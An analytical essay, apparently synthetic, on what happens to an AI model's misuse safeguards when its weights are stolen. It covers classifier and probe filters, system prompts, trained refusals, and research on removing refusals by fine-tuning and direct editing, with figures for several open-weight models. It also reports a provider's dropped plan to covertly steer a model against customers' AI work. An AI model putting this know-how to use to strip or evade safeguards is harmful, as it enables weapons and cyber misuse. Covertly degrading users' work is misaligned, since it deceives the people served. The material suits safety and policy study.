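# Stolen AI model weights and the loss of misuse safeguards

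## The claim that a stolen model is a model without safeguards

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training, billions of them in a large system. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access over a network. These are called closed models, as opposed to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model can use filters, account checks and monitoring to prevent misuse such as weapons development or cyberattacks. None of these would apply to a copy run by someone who had stolen the weights. This is why people often claim that a stolen model is a model without safeguards, and that theft therefore makes catastrophic misuse more likely. The first part of this claim is roughly true, with one important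 gap, but the second needs much more argument than it usually gets.

### What is in the weights and what is around them

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model can be written as a function $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of token $x_t$ given the tokens before it, where θ is the full list of weights. The surrounding code is short compared with θ, and nearly all of the difference in capability between models of the same design comes from θ.

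Training sets the weights θ in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, which lowers the sum $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The sum does not depend on who might later ask a question or why. A model that predicts virology textbooks well has learned some virology, and immediately after pretraining it will continue a dangerous question much as it continues a harmless one.

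Later training turns this text-continuer into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers, then reward it for the kinds of answer that human raters or other models prefer. They also reward it for declining harmful requests. This training makes further small changes to the same θ and does not add a separate rulebook for checking requests. It makes harmful answers improbable but does not necessarily erase the knowledge needed to compose them, which is why many researchers suspect that refusals are easier to remove than to train in. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text, which gives the model a gap in its knowledge instead of a habit of declining. Refusals and knowledge gaps are both built-in safeguards, so they are copied along with the weights.

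External safeguards are the software and staff around the model, and none of them are part of θ. When a customer sends a question to a closed model, an account system at the developer's data centre identifies the sender. A classifier (a separate, usually smaller model) may screen the request before the main model sees it, and another may screen the answer before it is sent. Software logs the exchange, and staff who find abuse in the logs can close the account or go to the police. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the model itself.

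In the same article, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home, where he says the safeguards "are gone". He is talking about open-weight models, but a thief with a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open one. However, only some of the safeguards are gone. The thief's copy comes without the company's filters and logs, but the refusals are still in the weights, and the thief has to remove them. How much this matters depends on how easily someone with the weights can train the refusals away.

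### Thefts that are not thefts of weights

Most news about "stolen" AI models concerns something other than stolen weights, usually distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains that distillation uses a "teacher" model to train a "student" that reproduces the teacher's abilities, often at much lower cost. The copier sends the teacher many requests, collects the answers and trains the student on them. The student ends up with its own weights, and the copier never obtains the teacher's.

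OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, shows how little this kind of copying has in common with a break-in. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026, all built on one prompting technique. It then found similar prompts from over 15,000 users and had shut down the whole campaign by 28 July. The alleged purpose was to extract reasoning that the service normally hides. OpenAI said Moonshot had not hacked its systems, broken any encryption or breached a database. The copiers used the service much as customers do, and OpenAI caught them through its usual customer monitoring.

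American politicians nonetheless describe distillation as theft. Representative Bill Huizenga's bill against "query-and-copy techniques" is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as The Straits Times reports. In September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. The joint report that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published in November found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Distillation may be a serious commercial and strategic problem, but its misuse risk differs from that of stolen weights. The student model does escape the teacher's filters, since its builder decides what filters it gets. But it learns only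 from answers that the teacher gave, and the teacher's safeguards exist to withhold the answers most useful to a weapon-maker.

A thief who steals an account key instead of the weights still faces the developer's filters and the model's refusals. A key is a long password that identifies a customer's software to the service. Criminals steal and resell keys in bulk, a trade that security firms call LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off access. The thief hides behind the victim's account, which makes bans and identity checks less effective. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes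 a decoy AI service set up by the security company Symantec. Attackers who found it sent it their full working instructions, which included a jailbreak, an input meant to get a safeguarded model to give help it would otherwise refuse. People who held the weights would have had other ways to get around the safeguards.

Research secrets, such as training methods, code and internal documents, can help a rival build its own model, but they are not themselves a working model. A Reuters investigation, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, describes several cases. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had charged with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model; OpenAI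 said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. Conversely, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he labels hastily written, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. He adds that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well.

Stealing a model's weights means copying a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The developer still has the original, may not notice the theft, and cannot revoke or update the copy.

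### The public record

On 1 October 2026 the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper described letters that Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had sent to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a hostile group outside any government could use stolen weights to endanger humanity at large, and that China could use them to wipe out the American lead. Only the first warning is about misuse. The second does not depend on safeguards, because a government that wants to catch up gains from the model's capability whether or not the model refuses some requests.

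Alper contrasted the many reported cases of distillation with thefts of weights. She wrote that the public knows of only a few such thefts, but she named none of them in her story. Some weights have leaked, including those of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, which Meta had already given to researchers. But as far as public reporting shows, no developer of a closed frontier model had confirmed a theft of its weights by December 2026.

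The closest case to a theft of a closed frontier model's weights came in October at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, which intruders breached twice. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the earlier breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and Inc. Russia both explicitly mention model weights, though Inc. Russia ties them to the later intrusion, on 23 and 24 October. So somebody probably did steal weights. They were very likely not those of a closed frontier model, because Fireworks' business is giving developers access to open models. The natural guess is that the thieves got customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. Engadget's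 *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports that Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells stolen access tokens, which suggests that the attackers were after access keys.

The absence of a disclosed weight theft is some evidence that none has happened, because other break-ins at these companies have become public. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, with the help of an Anthropic model, broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the store that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says the weights are not stored there. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic described the loss as business contacts and basic account records. The Indian Express reports both incidents, and in neither did anyone claim to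 have reached weights. However, these accounts come partly from the companies themselves, and both have enormous share offerings in prospect, which may give them a reason to play down a breach.

A competent thief would also keep quiet. Banerjee points out that revealing the theft of an American frontier model would harm a state diplomatically, and that discovery would push developers to tighten security, so the thief might get only one chance. Publishing the model or selling access to it would risk discovery, because the developer could have trained it to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase, and could try that passphrase on the suspect service. The lack of disclosed thefts is therefore fair evidence against thefts by people who wanted to show off or sell to the public. It is weak evidence against theft by an intelligence service, and hardly better against theft by a group that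 meant to use the model in private. Khanna had to write and ask, even as a congressman, which suggests that even well-placed outsiders cannot tell whether undisclosed thefts have happened.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that stealing model weights would increase the risk of serious misuse depends on five premises, each with an obvious weak point.

1. External safeguards do not travel with the weights. This is close to true by definition, but the thief may have to rent computers from someone else, who can watch for abuse too.
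2. Whoever holds the weights can remove the built-in safeguards cheaply. That is plausible for refusals and much less so for knowledge that the developer kept out of pretraining, since there the thief would have to put something in.
3. The thief can run the model well enough for the harm in question. Frontier models need a lot of specialised hardware and people who know how to use it, and a terabyte on a drive supplies neither.
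4. The stolen model gives this person more than an online service or an open-weight model would. Banerjee doubts that frontier weights are worth much at the margin if open-weight models trail them by only a couple of months.
5. Someone who obtains the model wants to cause grave harm and is able to. The attackers most likely to succeed against a frontier developer work for governments, which seldom want a pandemic.

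All five are matters of degree, so doubt about one usually weakens the conclusion without refuting it. The harder problem is that all five have to be true of the same people. Organisations with the chips and engineers to run a frontier model rarely want a massacre, and small groups that do want one rarely have the chips, let alone the skill to steal from OpenAI. A second transfer could move the weights from those able to steal them to those who want to misuse them, and Banerjee considers two kinds. A thief might sell the weights to other states, perhaps for $100 million or more, though he is unsure they would be worth the price. Or hacktivists might steal a model and put it on the internet out of conviction, which he thinks very unlikely unless AI comes to favour attackers over defenders so heavily that weak groups can break into the leading companies.

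## Which safeguards stay with the developer and which travel with the weights

The first premise, that external safeguards do not travel with the weights, is easiest to check where a developer has described its safeguards in detail, as Anthropic has. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and will not do certain work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 will do more of that work, for customers whom Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the release, the two have the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. The same was true of version 5 in June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and of version 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone who stole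 Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos's.

### One request, from login to review

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5.1 to turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. Before the model runs, the account system checks who is asking and can turn away banned customers and people in countries that Anthropic does not serve. The checks for Mythos are stricter, and at launch only a set of American organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. None of these checks apply to someone running a stolen copy, because they don't go through the account system.

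The account also determines the customer's tier. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for people who defend computer systems, and a Life Sciences Verification Program for professional biologists, which it developed with the US government. Admission to the biology program loosens only the biology safeguards, so a vetted biologist can use Mythos for laboratory research but still cannot get attack code from it. Since the weights are the same for everyone, the tier must be a setting on the servers that run them.

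Anthropic's software then puts a system prompt, which includes instructions on how to handle harmful requests, in front of the customer's text. Anthropic tested the prompt's effect by sending the model plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with the production filters off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the answers gave no help with the harm. With the one used on Anthropic's consumer site, 99.53% gave none, so harmful answers fell from about one in 19 to one in 200. A thief starts without Anthropic's prompt, at the 94.67% rate, and can write any instructions they like.

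The classifiers would probably stop the browser request. They work in two stages. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, the activations $h$. A probe in the usual linear form computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$, where the list $w$ and the number $b$ come from training on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The model already computes $h$ to answer, so the score takes almost no extra computation and Anthropic can run the probe on all traffic. Conversations that the probe flags go to the second stage, a separate language model. Anthropic trained this model on harmful exchanges, including simulated jailbreaks, and weighted the examples towards long tasks in which an AI model works on its own. The software combines the results of both stages to decide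 whether to block.

When a request to Fable is blocked, the software usually passes it to a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field, rather than refusing it. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article on the earlier Fable 5, reports that the customer sees a notice of the switch.

The probe reads the model's internal activity, but $w$ and $b$ are separate from the model's weights, and the model runs without computing $s$. A thief who takes only the weights therefore leaves both classifiers behind. A thief who also takes the surrounding software may get them, but can trivially switch them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters released with open-weight models are also trivial to disable for anyone who holds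 the model.

A developer can also interfere with the computation while the model runs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would hinder some work on building frontier AI, without telling the customer, by changing prompts or by steering, which means adding numbers to the model's activations to push its answer in some direction. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and reports that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after an angry reaction. Steering doesn't change the stored weights, so it too would stay with the developer if the weights were stolen.

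If the classifiers miss the browser request, the model may still decline it because of its training. This trained refusal is the first safeguard in the chain that is part of the weights, so anyone who steals the weights gets it too.

Some misuse becomes visible only afterwards, in a pattern across many requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic monitors for such patterns and keeps most customers' data for 30 days to do so. Under an arrangement in private testing in November, some companies keep these records on their own cloud storage. Automated monitoring runs there, and by default Anthropic leaves any human review to the customer. The monitoring therefore does not always run on the developer's machines, but it still depends on the customer using the developer's service.

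When reviewers find abuse, Anthropic can close the account or report the user, as it did in the biological weapons cases described earlier. It can also patch the service. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring virology and toxicology. Anthropic made both changes to a model already in use, which is further evidence that these limits are outside the weights. A stolen copy would receive neither change. Casper and colleagues draw a similar contrast at OpenAI, which rolled back a faulty update of GPT-4o in April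 2025 but has no way to recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from people who downloaded it.

| Safeguard | Where it runs | What happens to it after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and region checks | Account systems of the developer or its cloud partners | The thief never meets them |
| Vetted-access tiers | Settings on the service | The thief never meets them and has the top tier's weights |
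| System prompt | Text that the service adds to each conversation | Stays behind; the thief writes their own |
| Probe on internal activity | Beside the model, with its own small set of numbers | Stays behind, or the thief switches it off |
| Separate classifier and fallback model | The developer's servers, with their own weights | Stay behind, or the thief switches them off |
| Steering | The software that runs the model | Stays behind |
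| Trained refusals | The weights | The thief gets them and has to remove them |
| Knowledge or skills left out in training | The weights, as a gap | The thief gets the gap and has to fill it |
| Later review | Records held by the developer or its customer | The thief never meets it |
| Bans and reports to the police | The developer's staff | The thief has no account to ban or report |
| Patches and recall | The developer's servers | The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft |
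| DNA-synthesis screening, control of materials, patched software, policing | The outside world | The thief still faces them |

### How much of Fable's caution is outside the weights

Safeguards that stay with the developer account for nearly all of the difference in hacking ability between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers intervened throughout its tests of cyber capability. Opus 4.8 took over when they did, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic then ran the same weights with the safeguards off. In one test, the model received a set of known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and had to develop one into an attack that could read a secret file. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, against 131 for Opus 5. Someone who stole the weights would start from that level of skill, not the level that Fable's customers see. Even on Terminal-Bench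 4.0, an ordinary programming benchmark, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, and says that safeguard interventions probably lowered Fable's results.

Anthropic's system card overstates the point when it describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards at all. The 94.67% figure comes from the same weights with no system prompt and no filters, so the model still declines most openly harmful requests. Mythos lacks only some of the extra restrictions in two fields.

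For biology, the best evidence is Anthropic's own argument that the risk is low. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want a known chemical or biological weapon. It still considers the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible, because of its protections: real-time classifiers, control over who gets exemptions from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, quick responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. None of these is in the weights. After a theft, the security has failed, and the other protections do little about a copy on somebody else's machines. Anthropic's estimate therefore applies to the model as Anthropic serves it, and a theft would invalidate most of the reasoning behind it.

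Selling one model with two levels of safeguards also makes a break-in at the public service more damaging. Biologists will only pay for Mythos if its weights are good at biology, and Anthropic serves those same weights to the public behind filters. A developer could instead give the public a model that never learned the dangerous material, and keep the more capable one on fewer machines. The developer would have to train and run two models, and theft of the restricted one would be just as bad, but a break-in at the public service would yield much less.

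### Which copy the thief takes

A developer has many versions of a model because it saves snapshots throughout training. The released version contains all the trained refusals. A thief who takes that version gets a capable assistant, but has to remove or bypass the refusals before it will help with anything it was trained to refuse.

A purely pretrained version has no trained refusals, but it is also less useful than the released model. It only continues text, so if asked how to do something, it may produce a good answer, a list of similar questions or a made-up forum thread. A skilled team could turn it into an assistant, but much of the released model's ability in programming and research comes from expensive later training that the thief would have to replace.

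The helpful-only version, which has been through assistant training but not the training to refuse, would suit a malicious thief best. Developers make such versions for testing because a refusal to answer questions about pathogens looks like ignorance of them, so testers cannot learn how dangerous the model is. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 when biologists and chemists tried to plan attacks with it. It also uses a helpful-only model as an automated attacker against its own safeguards, and it lets outside evaluators test versions with and without the refusal training. Safety testing therefore routinely produces a copy with no trained refusals to remove, and if that copy is stolen, the second premise, about removing built-in safeguards, hardly matters.

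A helpful-only copy can still refuse requests and make mistakes. Anthropic's snapshot refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Testers also found errors of scale, and yields and doses that the model had guessed. Anthropic saw the same faults in the ordinary version but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only one. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others built on them. A group without expertise would therefore gain less from the stolen file than one might expect from a model that rarely refuses.

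### What the weights may still withhold

Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. One way is to filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data. In several of the experiments they review, models trained on filtered data knew much less about topics relevant to biological weapons, and one filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Another team found its filter ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field, and less well for narrow topics or for behaviors such as refusing requests. It is also unclear whether filtering could ever work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

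Fable and Mythos 5.1 do not seem to have a large gap in their knowledge of biology from data filtering. Anthropic filtered their training data in several ways, but the model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, against 0.221 for human experts. Answering multiple-choice questions is far from building a working weapon, but the score makes it hard to believe that filtering removed much virology, and a model meant for professional biologists would probably need that knowledge.

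According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also limited version 5.2's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, and left it roughly level with the older Opus 5.5 on them. The limit came from training, so it would travel with a stolen copy. It might slow a rival laboratory a little, but it would make no difference to someone trying to create a pathogen or attack a power grid.

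### When the stolen file is unusable

All of this applies only if the thief gets readable weights. A thief who takes an encrypted backup without the key cannot run the model. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about $10^{51}$ years to try half.

The developer has to decrypt the weights to use them, because the chips produce each token by multiplying activations by the actual weight values. Methods of computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. An intruder who controls the machine while the model is running may therefore be able to copy the decrypted weights from its memory, and an employee whose account can request the key can decrypt them without breaking the encryption. Once the decrypted weights are stolen, they are an ordinary file that the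 earlier encryption no longer protects.

Tying the weights to particular hardware is meant to close this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. A separate server sends the key only after the chip has proved cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. A file stolen from a disk or the network then works only on approved chips, which most thieves don't have.

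This protection is much stronger than ordinary encryption, but it works only while the protected area stays secure. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly extracted secrets from such areas on ordinary processors, and a flaw in the approved software or the key server could also expose the weights. The binding does not change the weights, so anyone who extracts them can run them on any large enough set of chips, because the operations are ordinary multiplication and addition.

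Hardware binding also has to cover every copy of the model. Locking down the released version is comparatively easy because the same software serves it all day. Researchers, however, constantly load, alter and compare training snapshots, and strict locks make that work harder. The helpful-only copies may well be less protected than the released one, although losing them would be more dangerous. Hardware binding also doesn't stop an intruder from secretly using the model on the developer's own machines, though the developer has some chance of noticing and can cut the intruder off.

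### Whether society's safeguards are enough

An obvious objection to these concerns is that the developer's safeguards are only one layer of protection. A stolen model cannot physically supply a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests against the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify who their customers are. Governments control access to some pathogens and chemicals, software companies fix flaws, and the police investigate plots. These controls work the same way whether or not somebody has stolen a model.

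Safeguards outside the developer's control can keep the absolute risk of misuse low, but theft can still multiply that risk. Suppose an attacker depends on the model, and let $d$ be the chance of getting past the developer's safeguards and $c$ the chance of then getting past all the others. The attempt succeeds with probability $dc$ before the theft and $c$ after it, so theft multiplies the risk by $1/d$, whatever the value of $c$. In a hypothetical case where the developer stops nine attempts in ten and society stops 99 in 100 of the rest, theft raises the chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

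How well society's controls work also depends on what the model can do. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that pass a synthesis company's screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. The model met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. It did as well as possible on the criteria for making the fragments and evading screening, but fell short on those for whether the pieces would work. Anthropic doubts that the test is very informative about real viruses and plans to drop it. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that screening would work as well against someone with a stolen model, and some companies don't screen their orders at all.

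Hacking doesn't require anything like a laboratory, so the main barrier is patched software. Mozilla had already fixed the Firefox flaws behind those 245 successful attacks in version 148, and the test left out the browser's outer layer of protection. The attacks would therefore fail against people who keep their browsers up to date. New flaws are a harder problem, but defenders gain an advantage as newer models come out. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer who says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of 5.1 when his team used it to search Firefox. A thief with only version 5.1 would be attacking code that defenders had already searched with a better model. That advantage depends on defenders getting the newer model early and on users installing the fixes, which hospitals and water companies are often slow to do.

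Theft weakens policing more directly than it weakens any other control. The police get some of their information about AI-assisted plots from developers who spot them in their logs, but a plotter with a private copy leaves no such logs for the developer to check. The police would have to rely on informants, suspicious purchases and the plotter's own mistakes, as they did before these models existed.

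## Removing trained-in refusals from a model one holds

The second premise, that a thief can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards, matters most when the stolen copy is the released version. Experiments on open-weight models support the premise for trained-in refusals, even in a model with about a trillion parameters (weights). They give much less support for the idea that a thief could cheaply teach a model dangerous skills it lacks.

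### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

Suppose someone asks a model a harmful question $x$. The chance of a useful answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{help} \mid x) \times p(y \mid x, \text{help}).$$

Refusal training pushes the chance that the model tries to help towards zero. It hardly affects the chance that an attempt is any good, because an example of a refusal contains no chemistry or virology that could overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

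Removing trained-in refusals means changing one yes-or-no decision, whereas filling a gap in the model's knowledge means teaching it thousands of facts and some skill in combining them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that calls the effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around capabilities that survive underneath. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) cites a similar finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

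The two main ways to remove refusals are further training and direct editing. Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the weights until the model stops declining. Direct editing, which its users call abliteration, needs no training. It finds a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusal and changes the weights to suppress it. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single such pattern accounted for refusal in 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers found several patterns, and Hadetskyi and colleagues found them spread more widely through very large models, so editing those models takes more work.

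### How far refusals fall

In the best-known early result, Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recounts that the computing cost less than $200. The model is weak by current standards, so we can infer little about danger from the result, but it was an early sign of how cheaply safety training could be removed.

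Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested whether the same thing happens as models get larger. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and used five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They asked each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and recorded the share it answered, the compliance rate $c$. They also gave it a multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology, which yielded an accuracy $a$. They multiplied the two to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capability", $E = a \times c$. The safety gap is the rise in $E$ when someone removes the safeguards:

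$$G = a'c' - ac,$$

where $a'$ and $c'$ are the values afterwards.

The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Because $a'$ is close to $a$, the gap in $E$ is roughly $a(c' - c)$, so it grows with the model's knowledge even if refusals fall equally far at every size. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% would raise $E$ from 0.04 to 0.81.

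These numbers measure how much the refusals were holding back better than they measure how close a user would be to a weapon. The test has four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The smallest model's 55% therefore represents very little knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, which would make $E$ too high.

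Hadetskyi and colleagues tried direct editing on a much larger scale, applying the same procedure to 24 open-weight models from ten developers. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model for authorised attacks on computer systems. The largest model they edited was Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Kimi K2 refused on standard tests, along with the average change across all 24 models.

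| Subject of the request | Kimi K2 before | Kimi K2 after | Average change, 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 88% | 51% | −15.5 points |
| Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% | −13.3 points |
| Misinformation | 98% | 74% | −22.3 points |
| Harassment | 88% | 74% | −14.0 points |
| Other illegal activity | 91% | 85% | −12.3 points |
| Copyright | 50% | 40% | −8.2 points |

The 88% refusal rate for chemical and biological requests offers little reassurance, because Hadetskyi and colleagues were trying to make a model that would help with hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. On their own test, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while it still refused all requests for explicit content. They also mention "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2, published by other people, that refuse only 0–20% of requests in any field. The model's size, a trillion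 parameters, therefore did not protect it from people who wanted to remove all its refusals.

The recipe failed completely on Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 but removed refusals in every field from Phi-4-mini, Gemma-27B and Llama Maverick. The outcome depended on the type of safety training and the model's architecture, not its size. These results are the best evidence that some refusals are harder to remove than others. But a thief with only one model can adapt the method to it or switch to further training, which Hadetskyi and colleagues did not try.

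The study also measured refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot", so an evasive or useless answer counted as compliance, which makes the edited models look somewhat more helpful than they were. The whole study took the equivalent of about 600 hours on a single chip. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is $1,800 for all 24 models.

### What the altered model loses

Removing refusals would matter less if it also ruined the model's other abilities, and crude methods do damage them. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model rate answers to harmless trivia questions. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, though larger models lost less. Direct editing caused no material loss, but the researchers lacked the hardware to try it on the 405-billion-parameter model. Hadetskyi and colleagues also found that editing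 did little damage, with a drop of at most 2.8 percentage points in any of their models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Tests made up of short questions may not detect damage that shows up in longer tasks. Breaking into a network, for example, can take hundreds of steps. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 200 steps 37% of the time. At 99% per step, that falls to 13%. Real models can notice some errors and try again, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a model whose exam score barely changes may still be worse at long tasks.

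A careful developer can apparently remove refusals without losing much capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own model gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights. Further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's staff needed only mild tuning to get this result, but they were using the company's own training software, and a thief working with unfamiliar code might do worse.

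### Adding skill is a different job

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is especially useful because it separates removing refusals from adding skill. After removing the refusals, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They also collected specialist data, some of which a novice could not have assembled.

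The altered model improved substantially in biology, though much of the gain came from web access and no longer refusing. One test requires long written answers about the stages of a biological attack. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered one scored above the human expert baseline, which was only about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness.

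Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The attempt to add hacking skill mostly failed. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training brought only a slight gain on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The altered model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These are failures of general competence that the model had already been trained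 extensively to overcome, and the extra hacking training did not fix them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the altered model below its "High" threshold in both fields. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices make known threats. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

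OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in reassuring results. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the other open-weight models the same training, which makes the comparison uneven. They acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller still. Their test was still much harsher than the usual check of whether the released version refuses.

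Because gpt-oss is less capable than a frontier model, these results offer only limited reassurance about the theft of one. OpenAI did not consider gpt-oss very dangerous even with its refusals removed. Someone who stole a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 could skip the expensive training and pay only to remove the refusals.

### Whether resistance can be built in

Some researchers have tried to make refusals withstand later changes to the weights, with poor results. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a government overview from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant training within minutes.

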